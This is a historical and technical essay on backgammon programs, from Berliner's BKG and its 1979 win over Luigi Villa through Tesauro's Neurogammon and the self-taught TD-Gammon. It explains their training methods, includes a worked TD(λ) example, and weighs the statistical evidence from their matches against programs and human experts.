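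A modern program could settle most of these arguments in minutes. The website Backgammon Galore links to a transcript of the match from its copy of Berliner's paper, but nobody seems to have published a computer analysis of the games. An analysis would show whether the 2-2 was a blunder, how serious the two cube errors were and how much of the result came from luck. It would be less useful for measuring how strong the players were, because a performance rating has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way over 230 decisions. If the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of decisions, it would be more than 4 points over 80.

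### How much one win can show

The score is weak evidence that BKG was as good as Villa. BKG won by six points, but by the rule of thumb for money play, luck alone moves the score by about 3√5, or 6.7 points, in five games. The rule is unreliable for so few games, but it correctly suggests that luck could account for BKG's lead.

Another way to see this is to compare two possibilities. Suppose BKG was either Villa's equal, with a 50% chance of winning the match, or a good intermediate player, with Berliner's one chance in three. A win is 1.5 times as likely in the first case as in the second. Take someone who thought before the match that there was a 10% chance the two were equal. After BKG's win, that chance should be

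(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.333) = 0.05 / 0.35 = 14%.

Someone who gave equality a 50% chance before the match should raise that to 60%. The result is stronger evidence if the weaker BKG had only Leiserson's 20% chance of winning. In that case, an initial estimate of 10% rises to 22%, so equality is still unlikely. With Berliner's figure, someone who started at 10% should think equality more likely than not only if BKG had won six such matches in a row.

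This calculation uses only the fact that BKG won. The 7–1 margin should strengthen the case only slightly, because so many of the points came from two lucky escapes.

The moves are better evidence of skill than the score, and they favour Villa. Berliner found eight positions where BKG and Villa disagreed and one choice was clearly better, and Villa was right in seven. If the two had been equally good, each would have been right about half the time, and Villa would have been right in at least seven only 3.5% of the time (9 cases in 256). Berliner may have given the champion the benefit of the doubt, so that figure is not precise. But it suggests that the plays should have made an observer less confident that BKG was Villa's equal, even though BKG won.

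Berliner wanted a longer series, or several short ones, but the next result he reported was from only a single exhibition game. In October 1979, BKG beat Barbara Glazer, who had won a strong invitational tournament in Chicago.

### What "world champion" meant in 1979

The world backgammon title went to the winner of a single knockout tournament, unlike the chess title, where a challenger has to beat the reigning champion in a long match. According to The Gammon Press' *World Backgammon Championship 1967 to 1979* (2015), the first event with that name took place in Las Vegas in 1967, and the championship was held in the Bahamas from 1976 to 1978. Monte Carlo hosted a separate European Championship. Late in 1978 the tobacco company Philip Morris stopped sponsoring the two tournaments. The new sponsor, Merit, would pay for only one, so the organisers combined them in Monte Carlo under the world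 title. Taki was still calling the event the European Championship in May 1979.

Other people used the title loosely too. The Gammon Press lists Billy Eisenberg as the 1975 champion, for a tournament in Las Vegas. The magazine Gammon (1980) credited Ezra Tissona, an Israeli professional, with winning the 1975 World Championships in Nassau. In Allen's report on the match, Les Boyd, the president of the International Backgammon Association, said he had won the world championship four years earlier.

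A knockout with a large field is a poor way to find the best player. Roger Dionne, who kept a diary of the week for Gammon, counted 347 entries in 1979, so the winner had to win eight or nine matches. A player with a 70% chance of winning each match would win eight in a row only about 6% of the time. Magriel, the defending champion, led his first match 13–2 and lost it 19–14. Tissona lost in the round of 32, although experts named him most often when a writer for Gammon asked them for the three best players in the world.

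Villa came close to losing the final as well. Robertie (1980), who later won the world title twice, analysed the 25-point match between Villa and the American Jeff Westheimer in *1979 Monte Carlo World Championship*. Villa trailed 5–15 and then 13–21. In game 21 Westheimer missed a chance to attack that might have won him a gammon, and with it the title. A few turns later he had three terrible rolls in a row, and Villa won a gammon worth four points. Robertie also faulted several of Villa's plays in that game. Villa went on to win the match 25–22.

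Villa was still a strong player. He was 34 and had learned backgammon only four years earlier, but he was the Italian champion, had won tournaments in St Tropez and St Moritz, and had left a well-paid insurance job to play full-time. He reached the World Championship final again in 2006 and finished second. The *Washington Post* called him nearly unheard of, while Dionne considered him world-class. He held the world title when BKG beat him, but there was little reason to think he was the best player alive.

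### Why Berliner thought the result mattered

Berliner nevertheless called BKG's win the most important result so far in contests between machines and people. No program had previously beaten a reigning world champion at a recognised game of the mind. He pointed out that no program could compete with the best players at bridge or poker, which also mix skill and chance. He argued that a program needed comparable skill to meet a world-class player on nearly equal terms.

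That argument is hard to reconcile with Berliner's estimate that a good intermediate player would win one such match in three, because a single win then cannot show that the two sides played on nearly equal terms. How BKG played is better evidence for his case. Spectators had expected a publicity stunt, but by his account they saw a program whose mistakes only the best players could spot. Some of its best plays surprised the experts. It found them by evaluating positions with almost no search, while the best chess programs then relied on examining hundreds of thousands of positions per move.

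Berliner acknowledged that the title was not at stake, that a match to seven points was too short to be conclusive, and that BKG had the better dice. He also thought the clumsy robot might have kept Villa from taking the program seriously at first, though he added that $5,000 should have been enough to hold a champion's attention. First prize in the tournament was $42,336, before any share of the auction pool. He would not claim that BKG was better at backgammon than Northwestern University's leading chess program was at chess.

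Villa took the defeat badly. Allen's report quotes him as saying, "The machine was lucky", and describes Italian spectators shouting insults at the machine. Berliner told Villa that they both knew who was the better player. Boyd had once come back from 0–9 to win 25–24, so he knew how little a run of seven points could mean, but he still thought the machine had won fairly.

Later accounts soon omitted these qualifications. Jeremy Bernstein wrote in *The New Yorker* in 1981 that backgammon now had, "in effect, a machine world champion". The passage, reproduced in Afflictor's *Backgammon Is Now The First Board Or Card Game With, In Effect*, also gives the score as seven games to one, though there were only five games. The on-screen introduction to a later version, BKG 9.9, said that the program had beaten Villa, and at least one copy was still running in 1992, according to another reply in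 the Taylor thread.

In 1982, the expert players Woolsey and Goulding still considered Berliner's program the best and thought it had played surprisingly well against Villa. But they wrote that even the best backgammon programs made plays an advanced intermediate would sneer at, and that the top players did not yet need to worry about being replaced.

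## Neurogammon: a neural network trained on expert play, 1987 to 1989

Berliner worked out BKG's formulas by hand. In the mid-1980s Gerald Tesauro, a strong backgammon player at the University of Illinois, and Terrence Sejnowski of Johns Hopkins University tried to get a neural network to learn its weights from examples of good play. Tesauro later used the same idea in Neurogammon, which won the backgammon event at the first Computer Olympiad in 1989, though it was probably no stronger than BKG had been ten years earlier.

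### What a neural network is

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable weights. In its simplest form, it is a weighted sum of numbers describing a position, like BKG's original formula. Most networks add a layer of "hidden units" between the inputs and the output. Each hidden unit computes its own weighted sum of the inputs and converts it to a value in a fixed range, such as 0 to 1. The output is a weighted sum of these values.

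The squashing lets the effect of one input depend on the others. Berliner achieved this with his application coefficients, but he had to decide what each one should depend on.

A network's weights start out random. During training, the computer feeds in an example with a known answer, compares the output with that answer, and changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The usual method for calculating these changes is backpropagation. If training goes well, the network also gives good answers for positions outside the examples.

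### Moves scored by an expert

A conventional program listed the legal moves, and the network only had to score them. Tesauro and Sejnowski used a simple algorithm for pure races and did not attempt doubling.

Tesauro, acting as the expert, scored plays in 3,202 positions from −100 for the worst possible to +100 for the best. According to Tesauro and Sejnowski's *A Parallel Network that Learns to Play Backgammon* (1989), about 1,250 of the positions came from textbooks, including ones by Cooke, Holland and Magriel. About 1,000 came from games Tesauro played against himself. Another 800 came from games involving the network, mostly positions it had misplayed, and Tesauro made up the last 150 to correct particular faults.

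He scored only a few plays in each position, because scoring all of them would have taken too long. The computer skipped most of the unscored plays during training. It gave the rest random scores between −65 and +35, on the assumption that a play he had left unscored was more likely to be bad than good.

The network had 459 inputs. Most of them described how many checkers stood on each point before and after the play, and the way they encoded this mattered a lot. In an early version, one input switched on both when a play made a new point and when it added a checker to a point the player already held. New points are valuable, so the network learned a large positive weight for that input and began piling checkers uselessly onto its 5-point. Tesauro and Sejnowski fixed this by giving the two cases separate inputs.

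They also supplied eight hand-made features. Six were simple counts and descriptions, such as the number of points held in each home board. The other two were the chance of a blot being hit and the chance of a trapped checker escaping a blockade. Berliner had calculated both for BKG.

### Results against Gammontool and Tesauro

The main test opponent was Gammontool, a program from the computer maker Sun Microsystems that played at a competent intermediate level. The results below come from Tesauro and Sejnowski's *A 'Neural' Network that Learns to Play Backgammon* and count games won, ignoring gammons. The last column shows how often the network chose the expert's play in 1,000 test positions not used in training.

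| Network | Games won against Gammontool | Agreement with the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Best version | 59% ± 3 | 54% |
| Gammontool's features instead of the usual eight | 54% ± 3 | 49% |
| No hidden units | 50% ± 3 | 49% |
| No training on unscored plays | 45% ± 3 | 50% |
| No hand-made features | 41% ± 2 | 49% |

The hand-made features made the biggest difference. Without them the network lost to Gammontool, so it had not learned the game from raw positions and expert scores alone. The network that used Gammontool's own features had much the same information as its opponent but learned how to weigh it. It won 54% of its games, which suggests that training set the weights better than Gammontool's programmers had, though the margin is small enough that it could be luck.

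Agreement with the expert was a poor guide to strength. The bottom four networks agreed with Tesauro about equally often, but their results against Gammontool ranged from 41% to 54%. Counting agreements gives a disagreement over two nearly equal plays the same weight as a blunder that loses the game.

Tesauro also played 20 games against one of the networks and lost 11–9. He and Sejnowski did not conclude that the network was better, because it made at least one potentially fatal blunder in each of nine games and still won five of them. They thought one or two wins from those nine would have been more typical. Added to the six it won in the 11 games without a serious mistake, that would give it seven or eight wins out of 20, or 35–40%. A player with that chance of winning each game would win at least 11 out of 20 between 5% and 13% of the time.

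Tesauro and Sejnowski tested the network on the 4-2 roll from BKG's first game against Villa, where BKG had used separate terms for immediate and later risk. The network had an input only for immediate risk, but it chose the same play as BKG by a clear margin. It had presumably learned from the examples that experts tend to move checkers to safety together in such positions.

### Learning from choices instead of scores

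A position from Magriel's textbook shows a weakness in training on scores. White is well behind late in the game and has rolled a 6-5. White can hit a Black blot or bring two checkers together on the 3-point to make another point in the home board. White must hit, because another chance is unlikely and the race is almost certainly lost. On a scale from 0 to 1, the network scored the hit 0.95 and the new point 0.98, so it did not hit.

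In most positions of this type there is nothing to hit, and making the point is the best play. The training set therefore contained many examples in which the expert had scored that play very highly. Adding this one position with a large negative score for making the point had no effect. Tesauro had to create about 20 similar positions before the network learned to hit.

The right score for a play depended on White's other options for the roll, but the network scored each play without information about those options. In *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training*, Tesauro avoided this problem by training the network on pairs of plays. For each pair, the correct output was 1 if the expert preferred the first play and 0 if he preferred the second.

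Suppose, with invented numbers, that the new network values the position after the hit at 1.2 and the position after the new point at 1.5. The difference, −0.3, is squashed into an output of about 0.43. The expert chose the hit, so the output should have been 1. Training changes the weights to raise the hit's value and lower the new point's, and further training can put the hit ahead. The new point only has to score lower than the hit, so it can still score higher than other quiet plays when there is nothing to hit.

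This also made the training data much easier to collect, because experts are used to choosing moves rather than scoring them. Tesauro, who had by then moved to IBM, recorded 400 games in which he played both sides. Each decision showed that he preferred one play to all the other legal ones, including obviously bad plays he would never have bothered to score.

A network that compares positions in pairs could rank A above B, B above C and C above A. Tesauro prevented this by building the network from two matching halves. Each half reduced one position to a single number, and the output depended only on which number was larger. After training, the program needed only one half, which it could use as an ordinary evaluation function.

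| Test | Trained on scores | Trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with Tesauro in the largest class of positions | 58% | 65% |
| Games won against Gammontool | 59% of 500 | 64% of 2,000 |
| Games won against Tesauro | about 35% of 100 | 42% of 400 |

The improvement against Gammontool is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real. The improvement against Tesauro could more easily be luck, since the older network played him only 100 times. But the new network's 400 games against Tesauro are enough to show that he was still the better player, because an equal opponent would win 42% or less only about once in a thousand such series.

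Tesauro also found that the new network made fewer and less serious mistakes than the older one, which had made an atrocious blunder about every other game, often for no apparent reason. He could usually see why the new network made its mistakes. It was also much simpler, with about 300 weights instead of 8,000. It had no hidden units because adding them did not improve its play, a result Tesauro could not explain.

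### The 1989 Computer Olympiad

Neurogammon 1.0 did use hidden units. It had separate networks for different stages of the game and another for doubling decisions. In August 1989 Tesauro entered it in the first Computer Olympiad, a week of contests between programs at the Park Lane Hotel in London. The Chessprogramming wiki's page *1st Computer Olympiad* lists five other backgammon entrants, including programs sold under Saitek and Mephisto, two brands of electronic chess sets.

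| Program | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Neurogammon | 5 | 0 |
| Video Gammon | 3 | 2 |
| Saitek Backgammon | 3 | 2 |
| Mephisto Backgammon | 2 | 3 |
| Backbrain | 2 | 3 |
| A.I. Backgammon | 0 | 5 |

According to Tesauro (1989), in *Neurogammon Wins Computer Olympiad*, it was the first learning program ever to win a tournament.

If all six programs had been equally good, Neurogammon would have had a 1 in 32 chance of winning all five contests. But people would have noticed a perfect score by any of the six, and the chance that one of them would achieve one was 6 in 32, or 19%. The results are stronger evidence when combined with the earlier tests, which had already given good reason to expect Neurogammon to be the strongest entrant.

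The five wins would be better evidence of a real advantage if the contests were long, but the cross-table in Game AI Forum's *1st Computer Olympiad, Backgammon* gives only a win or a loss for each. If Neurogammon had a 64% chance of winning any single game, as the comparison-trained networks had against Gammontool, it would win five single games in a row 11% of the time. If each contest were the best of nine games, it would win each one 81% of the time and all five 35% of the time. Even then, five results could not measure the advantage precisely.

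The wins are also weak evidence of how Neurogammon compared with human players, because the table covers only contests between programs, and most commercial programs of the time played at a weak intermediate level. Enderton (1991) recalled in a newsgroup discussion that BKG, the program that beat Villa, did not take part in any of the Computer Olympiads, so Neurogammon did not have to beat it there. He still thought Neurogammon was probably the best backgammon program in the world.

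### The limits of imitation

A program trained to copy an expert also learns the expert's mistakes. If Tesauro regularly misplayed some type of position, the training data rated his play above better ones. Tesauro and Sejnowski accepted that the program could not surpass its teacher, except perhaps in "thoroughness and endurance". A stronger teacher would have raised this limit but not removed it. Experts also disagreed with each other, as Cooke and the professionals in Monte Carlo had over BKG's 2-2. Tesauro later wrote that experts had come to reject many beliefs about backgammon that almost all of them once held.

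Imitation also depends on how well the examples cover the game. The first network often played badly when one side was bearing off and the other could still hit its checkers, because the training set contained few such positions. The 400 recorded games were a much larger source, but Tesauro had made every move in them, so they contained only positions that his own style of play led to. If Neurogammon made a mistake that he would not have made, it could reach a position unlike any in the games and have little to guide its next move.

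The recorded choices also did not show how much each decision mattered. The training target was 1 both for a play that was better by a hundredth of a point and for one that saved the game. The network did not learn from who won, either.

The comparison-trained networks still lost to Tesauro, whose examples they had learned from. More examples might have closed that gap, but he could realistically hope only for a program that played about as well as he did. By 1992 he had found that a network could reach at least the same level by playing against itself, with no expert examples.

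Tesauro rated Neurogammon a strong intermediate player and BKG between very strong intermediate and weak advanced. By those ratings, Neurogammon was not clearly better than BKG and may have been slightly worse. Their results against other programs cannot show which was stronger, because they faced different opponents under different scoring.

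## TD-Gammon: how a network taught itself the game

Neurogammon learned by imitating Gerald Tesauro's moves, so his skill limited how good it could become. His next program, TD-Gammon, learned from games in which it played both sides. TD stands for temporal-difference learning, in which a program adjusts each prediction towards the next one. The computer scientist Richard Sutton had published the form Tesauro used in 1988, but nobody seems to have tried it on anything as complicated as a whole game of backgammon. In 1991 a network that started with only the rules matched Neurogammon. When Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-made features, the new program played better than any earlier backgammon program.

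### From a position to a choice of play

The first networks received only the raw position, as 198 numbers. Sutton and Barto describe the full encoding in their textbook chapter *Applications and Case Studies*. Every point on the board has four inputs for White's checkers and four for Black's. The first is 1 if there is a single checker on the point, the second is 1 if there are two or more, and the third is 1 if there are exactly three. If there are n checkers and n is more than three, the fourth is (n − 3)/2. A stack of five appears as 0, 1, 0, 1. The points take up 24 × 8 = 192 inputs, and the other six record the checkers on the bar, the checkers borne off and whose turn it is.

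This encoding contains no strategy, such as a measure of blot danger or blocking, but it does reflect experience with neural networks. The second checker on a point makes the point safe while the fifth adds little, and separate inputs make it easy for a network to weigh these checkers differently.

The inputs feed a layer of hidden units. The best of these networks had 40, which gave it about 8,000 weights. The hidden units feed four outputs, which estimate the chances of a single win for White, a gammon for White, a single win for Black and a gammon for Black. Tesauro left out triple wins because they are so rare. Tesauro (1992), in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, turned the four estimates into White's expected payoff:

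p₁ + 2p₂ − p₃ − 2p₄

This is White's equity, ignoring the doubling cube. The program uses the same network for both sides. It picks the play that leads to the highest equity when White is moving and the lowest when Black is.

### The learning rule

During a game the network estimates White's chance of winning from each position. If the estimate rises from 50% to 60% in one turn, either White was lucky or the 50% was too low. Whatever the cause, the learning rule adjusts the weights slightly to move the earlier estimate toward the later one. The luck averages out over many games, because White's true chance of winning from a position is the average of White's true chances from the positions that can follow it.

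The rule is called TD(λ). For one output, the change in the weights after turn t is

wₜ₊₁ − wₜ = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) (∇Yₜ + λ∇Yₜ₋₁ + λ²∇Yₜ₋₂ + … + λᵗ⁻¹∇Y₁)

- w stands for the network's weights, and t counts turns by either side.
- Yₜ is the forecast for the position at turn t, so Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ is the change in the forecast.
- α is the learning rate, a small number that keeps any one game from changing the weights much.
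- ∇Yₜ is the gradient, which gives the effect on the forecast of a small increase in each weight. Backpropagation calculates it.
- λ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly a change in the forecast also corrects the forecasts for earlier positions.

At the end of the game, the actual result z replaces the next forecast. For each output, z is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it did not. The program adds up the changes from all four outputs.

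A network with a single weight, w, can show the arithmetic. Suppose w is 0.5 and the network forecasts White's winning chance as w times one input, x. (A real network also squashes its output, but without that step the gradient is just x.) In three successive positions x is 1.0, 1.2 and 1.6, so the forecasts are 0.50, 0.60 and 0.80. White then wins. Let α be 0.1, and suppose the program adds up the changes and applies them after the game. TD-Gammon instead applied them after every move.

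| Change in the forecast | Change in w at λ = 0 | Change in w at λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.1 × 0.10 × 1.0 = 0.010 | 0.1 × 0.10 × 1.0 = 0.010 |
| 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.1 × 0.20 × 1.2 = 0.024 | 0.1 × 0.20 × (1.2 + 0.7 × 1.0) = 0.038 |
| 0.80 to 1 (the win) | 0.1 × 0.20 × 1.6 = 0.032 | 0.1 × 0.20 × (1.6 + 0.7 × 1.2 + 0.49 × 1.0) = 0.059 |
| Total | 0.066 | 0.107 |

The weight increases to 0.566 at λ = 0 and to 0.607 at λ = 0.7, where earlier positions also get credit for later rises. At λ = 0, the first position contributes 0.010 to the total, because only the rise from 0.50 to 0.60 counts for it. At λ = 0.7, it also gets 70% of the credit for the second rise and 49% for the third, so it contributes 0.034. At λ = 1, later rises count in full, and the rule amounts to training every position on the final result.

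Even at λ = 0, a win eventually affects the forecasts for early positions. The forecast for the last position moves towards the result, and in later games the forecasts for the positions before it move towards its new value. Tesauro used α = 0.1 and λ = 0.7 for his first experiments, and found that smaller values of λ worked about as well and larger ones seemed to do worse. After 1992 he set λ to 0, which halved the computing time, according to the encyclopedia article *TD-Gammon*.

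Nothing guaranteed that this training would work. Mathematicians had proved that TD(λ) reaches the right predictions, but their proofs covered only linear networks under restrictive conditions, and only tasks that involve predicting without also choosing moves. Because the network learned from its own games, those games changed as it learned, and it could have settled on a poor strategy that happened to do well against itself.

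### Starting from random weights

Tesauro began with simple endings in which both sides are bearing off, where he could check the network against exact tables. With enough hidden units, self-taught networks chose the right play about as often as networks trained on some 1,700 of his own choices. They also did nearly as well as expert-trained networks in longer races. He then trained a network on whole games, expecting it to do poorly and serve only as a baseline for more sensible methods.

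The untrained networks found the right play about 5% of the time, and their games could last thousands of turns, compared with 50 or 60 between competent players. Within a few thousand games, the networks had learned to hit blots, play safe and make new points, and they learned subtler ideas after tens of thousands. The largest network, with 40 hidden units, trained for 200,000 games, which took two weeks on an IBM workstation.

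Tesauro tested TD-Gammon mainly against Sun's Gammontool, as he had Neurogammon. He estimated that human beginners would win about 40% of games against Gammontool, decent intermediates 60% and experts 75%.

| Network | Games won against Gammontool |
|---|---|
| Random weights | about 1% |
| Raw board, trained on expert choices | 59.4% |
| Neurogammon 1.0 | 65% |
| Raw board, trained by self-play | 66.2% |
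| Neurogammon's features, trained by self-play | 73% |

The second and fourth rows are the fairest comparison, because those networks had the same inputs and differed in how they learned. The expert-trained network had learned from more than 15,000 positions. The self-taught network won 55% of 10,000 games against it. Luck typically shifts a score over that many games by only half a percentage point, so the advantage was real. Another 10,000 games between the self-taught network and Neurogammon ended 50–50. The Gammontool scores overstate how well the self-taught network played, because Gammontool took over both sides once a game became a race, which was the part that network played worst.

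The self-taught network won more games than the expert-trained one, but it agreed with Tesauro's answers less often on 500 test positions. Tesauro had chosen the correct answers himself, so the test partly measured how closely a network copied his style. He noticed that the expert-trained networks had picked up his fondness for blocking, which led to complicated positions they could not handle. The self-taught networks tended to run and hit instead, and had at least trained on the positions that this style produced.

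The network had also learned some useful features on its own. Tesauro could see in the weights that one hidden unit responded to Black's lead in the race and another to the conditions for a successful attack by Black, such as points held in Black's home board and White checkers on the bar. Researchers had wanted programs that could discover features like these since Arthur Samuel's work on the game of checkers in the 1950s. Justin Boyan, then a student at Cambridge, soon repeated the experiment and confirmed Tesauro's results in his thesis (Boyan 1992).

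The bottom row of the table describes the network that became TD-Gammon 1.0. Tesauro's conference paper *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, which has the same title as the longer article, reported that the network had 80 hidden units and more than 25,000 weights. Training took over 300,000 games and more than a month. The network won nearly 60% of its games against Neurogammon, though both programs had the same hand-made features. From then on, TD-Gammon taught itself how to weigh its features, but people had designed some of them.

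### The versions from 1991 to 1998

| Version | Year | Hidden units | Games of self-play | Search depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 1991 | 40 | 200,000 | 1-ply |
| 1.0 | 1991 | 80 | over 300,000 | 1-ply |
| 2.0 | 1992 | 40 or 80 | 800,000 | 2-ply |
| 2.1 | 1993 | 80 | 1.5 million | 2-ply |
| 3.0 | 1995 | 80 or 160 | 1.5 million | 3-ply |
| 3.1 | 1998 | 160 | over 6 million | 3-ply |

Version 0.0 is a later name for the network without hand-made features. Sutton and Barto give it 300,000 training games, but Tesauro's articles give 200,000. Sutton and Barto list 40 hidden units for version 2.0, but *TD-Gammon* lists 80. For version 3.0, Sutton and Barto give 80 in their table and 160 in their text. Tesauro's 1995 article resolves neither discrepancy in network size, because it gives no size for version 2.0 and stops at version 2.1.

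Tesauro used "1-ply" for evaluating plays with no further lookahead, which GNU Backgammon calls "0-ply". At 2-ply, TD-Gammon first ranked the plays without lookahead and kept the best four or five. For each of these, it went through the opponent's 21 distinct rolls, picked the reply that looked best for each roll, and averaged the resulting values, weighted by the probability of each roll. The 3-ply versions looked one turn further ahead.

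Tesauro and Galperin, in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, measured how much a second ply of search improved TD-Gammon's play on about 800 positions. Version 2.1 lost an average of 0.0120 points per move at 1-ply and 0.0084 at 2-ply, a reduction of 30%. The correct answers came from rollouts by version 2.1 at 1-ply, so they may have been slightly biased toward its own choices. A third ply added an estimated further 0.07 to 0.08 points per game.

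### Why it worked in backgammon

TD-Gammon's equity estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, but it could choose between plays that differed by a hundredth. Tesauro explained that the errors cancel because the plays available for one roll lead to similar positions, and a network tends to make similar errors on similar positions. If it overrates all of them by about 0.1, their order stays the same.

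His 1992 article gives an example of two plays, A and B, whose true winning chances are 84.6% and 84.0%. One network estimates 84.2% for A and 84.3% for B, so it picks the wrong play even though both estimates are very accurate. Another estimates 71.9% and 62.1%, which are badly wrong but still lead it to pick the right play.

Tesauro thought the dice helped the network learn. They take it into a wide variety of positions even if its own style is narrow. In a game without dice, a self-taught program can keep playing the same few kinds of game and never reach the positions where its strategy fails. Researchers had seen this happen in checkers and Go. Dice also help bring every game to an end, as does the rule that pieces only move forward unless the opponent hits them. In some other games, two random players might repeat moves forever, and a network would never receive a result to learn from.

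Chance also makes the target easier to learn, because networks fit smooth functions more easily than ones that jump. A backgammon position has an expected result on a continuous scale, and a small change in the position usually changes that result only a little. In chess, a position is a win, a loss or a draw with perfect play, and moving one pawn can change the outcome.

The last part of Tesauro's explanation is that the network learned simple ideas first. Ideas such as "blots are bad" and "points are good" need only a fixed weight for each feature, as in the first version of BKG. In backgammon, such a linear formula plays better than a typical human beginner, so the network soon had sensible games to learn from. It learned the exceptions later. For example, a player's 7-point is valuable as a block and a landing place while other checkers still have to come home, but becomes a liability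 once they are all past it. Tesauro suspected that chess and Go would be harder to learn this way because a piece's value there depends more on the pieces around it.

These explanations are plausible. Tesauro observed the early linear stage and the size of the errors directly, but the other evidence comes mostly from comparisons with other games. He did not test each explanation separately.

### Did the learning rule deserve the credit?

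Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, argued that TD-Gammon owed much of its success to the game itself. To show this, they replaced TD learning with hill-climbing, about the simplest method that could work, which keeps random changes that seem to help and discards the rest. Their network had 20 hidden units and 3,980 weights, all starting at zero. They copied the current network, the champion, made small random changes to the copy, and had this challenger play the champion. If the challenger won, they moved the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the challenger's.

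In Pollack and Blair's first attempt, a winning challenger replaced the champion. The networks improved quickly but then stuck at a mediocre level, because weaker challengers could win by luck. If four games were independent, a challenger that won only 40% of games against the champion would still win at least three of the four 18% of the time. Pollack and Blair therefore moved the champion's weights only 5% of the way toward a winning challenger's, and had the networks play each set of dice rolls twice with the sides reversed. They required a challenger to win three games out of four at first, then five out of six, and later seven out of eight.

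After 100,000 rounds, the network won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a free program Tesauro had trained on expert choices. Pollack and Blair's best networks won about 45%. When they repeated the run ten times, raising the standards on the same timetable, only one of the ten networks was competitive, apparently because the others had faced the stricter standards too early. When they instead raised the standard only once challengers were winning often enough, all ten runs produced competitive players.

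They thought backgammon suited self-play because either side can usually still win. They took 100 positions from each stage of the network's games and played each one out with 200 sequences of dice rolls. While the two sides could still hit each other, the chance of winning typically stayed between 15% and 85%, so a good or bad move could still affect the result and the network could learn from it. In Monopoly, by contrast, an early lead tends to grow until the other players have no hope of winning. They also found that networks learned better against themselves than against any of three fixed opponents, presumably because an equal opponent kept the games close.

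Pollack and Blair believed that their networks were about as good as Tesauro's of 1992, but nobody had tested Tesauro's against Pubeval. Tesauro (1998) reported that test in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, with 10,000 games for each network. His networks with 10, 20 and 40 hidden units won 50.7%, 55.7% and 60.2% of their games. The one with 20 had almost the same design as Pollack and Blair's, which had won 40–45%. Tesauro estimated the difference at 400 to 550 points on the rating scale used in tournaments, about the gap between an average player and a world-class one. The test slightly disadvantaged his network, because it had learned to play for gammons and only wins were counted.

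Tesauro suspected that hill-climbing had taught the network only the linear part of the game. Pubeval is linear, with one set of fixed weights for races and another for everything else, so a network that had learned anything more should have beaten it. When Tesauro repeated the experiment, his best network won 41% of its games against Pubeval, and its weights were still very small when it stopped improving. The squashing function is nearly a straight line for small inputs, so hidden units with such small weights do almost nothing that a linear formula couldn't.

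Tesauro's figures refute the claim that the two methods had reached similar levels. The hill-climbing result is still surprising, as he acknowledged, because one might have expected random changes to thousands of weights to produce no improvement. It supports his view that a decent linear strategy is easy to find in backgammon. The case for reversibility as the cause is weaker, because Pollack and Blair measured it only in backgammon and not in games with more or less of it.

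Later work also suggests that the limit came from hill-climbing rather than from evolution in general. *GP-Gammon* (2005) described programs evolved by genetic programming, which changes and recombines whole programs instead of adjusting a network's weights. The best won 58% of 1,000 games against Pubeval, a result between those of Tesauro's networks with 20 and 40 hidden units.

### Endgames and doubling

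Tesauro found that a network learning from results played worse near the end of the game, even though the result is closest there. The network trained on whole games agreed with him on only about 65% of racing positions, much less often than networks trained on races alone. In the bearing-off experiments, the forecasts became less accurate as the end approached. A simple count of the steps each side has left is a good guide in a long race but a poor one when only a few checkers remain.

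Errors probably cancel less there too, because with three or four checkers left, two plays can lead to quite different positions. A person can also work out the answer in these positions. Woolsey, who analysed dozens of TD-Gammon's games, found its technique imperfect when building a home board with no opponent in the way, or when bringing checkers home past a point the opponent still held there. Tesauro expected a 3-ply search to remove many of these errors.

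TD-Gammon was also weak at doubling, because Tesauro trained the network without the doubling cube. He later added a formula from the 1970s that turned the network's equity estimates into doubling decisions, so the network never learned from the results of its doubles.

Shared errors do not cancel in a doubling decision as they do in a choice between two plays, because the program compares a single estimate with a fixed threshold. The basic rule is to accept a double with at least a 25% chance of winning, which corresponds to an equity of −0.50. Suppose the true equity is −0.56, but the network estimates it at −0.46. The program accepts and loses an average of 1.12 points at the doubled stake, when it would have lost only 1 by conceding. In practice the losses were usually small, and Robertie described version 2.1's doubling mistakes as minor.

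## TD-Gammon against human experts, 1991 to 1998

BKG beat Villa in their match, although its author thought Villa was the better player. TD-Gammon narrowly lost four series against leading players between 1991 and 1998, but analysis of the games suggests that it made smaller errors than its opponents in the last two.

### Four narrow defeats

The first series took place in late 1991. Bill Robertie, the world champion of 1983 and 1987, spent most of a day in October playing 31 games against version 1.0, which he published with light notes in *Learning from the Machine* (1993). Games against Paul Magriel, the 1978 world champion, and Malcolm Davis, then ranked 11th in the world, brought the total to 51, and TD-Gammon finished 13 points behind.

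Version 2.0 first played in public at the 1992 World Cup, where it played 38 exhibition games and lost by 7 points overall. Its opponents included Kit Woolsey, Kent Goulding, Wilcox Snellings and two former champions, Joe Sylvester and Joe Russell. IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* gives the result as 19 wins and 19 losses, so the program's losses must have been larger on average than its wins. Either weak doubling or bad luck in a single high-stakes game could explain this.

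Robertie played version 2.1 in 1993, this time over 40 games. According to Tesauro, he trailed until the last game and won the session by one point. In 1998 Davis played 100 games against version 3.1 at an artificial intelligence conference and won by 8 points.

| Year | Version | Opponents | Games | TD-Gammon's score | Points per game | Standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
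| 1991 | 1.0 | Robertie, Magriel, Davis | 51 | −13 | −0.25 | 21 |
| 1992 | 2.0 | Leading players at the World Cup | 38 | −7 | −0.18 | 18 |
| 1993 | 2.1 | Robertie | 40 | −1 | −0.03 | 19 |
| 1998 | 3.1 | Davis | 100 | −8 | −0.08 | 30 |

The last column uses the rule of thumb that luck gives the score a standard deviation of about 3√N points over N games. All four scores are within one standard deviation of zero. The 1991 loss is the largest relative to its standard deviation, but a program exactly as good as its opponents would do at least that badly 27% of the time.

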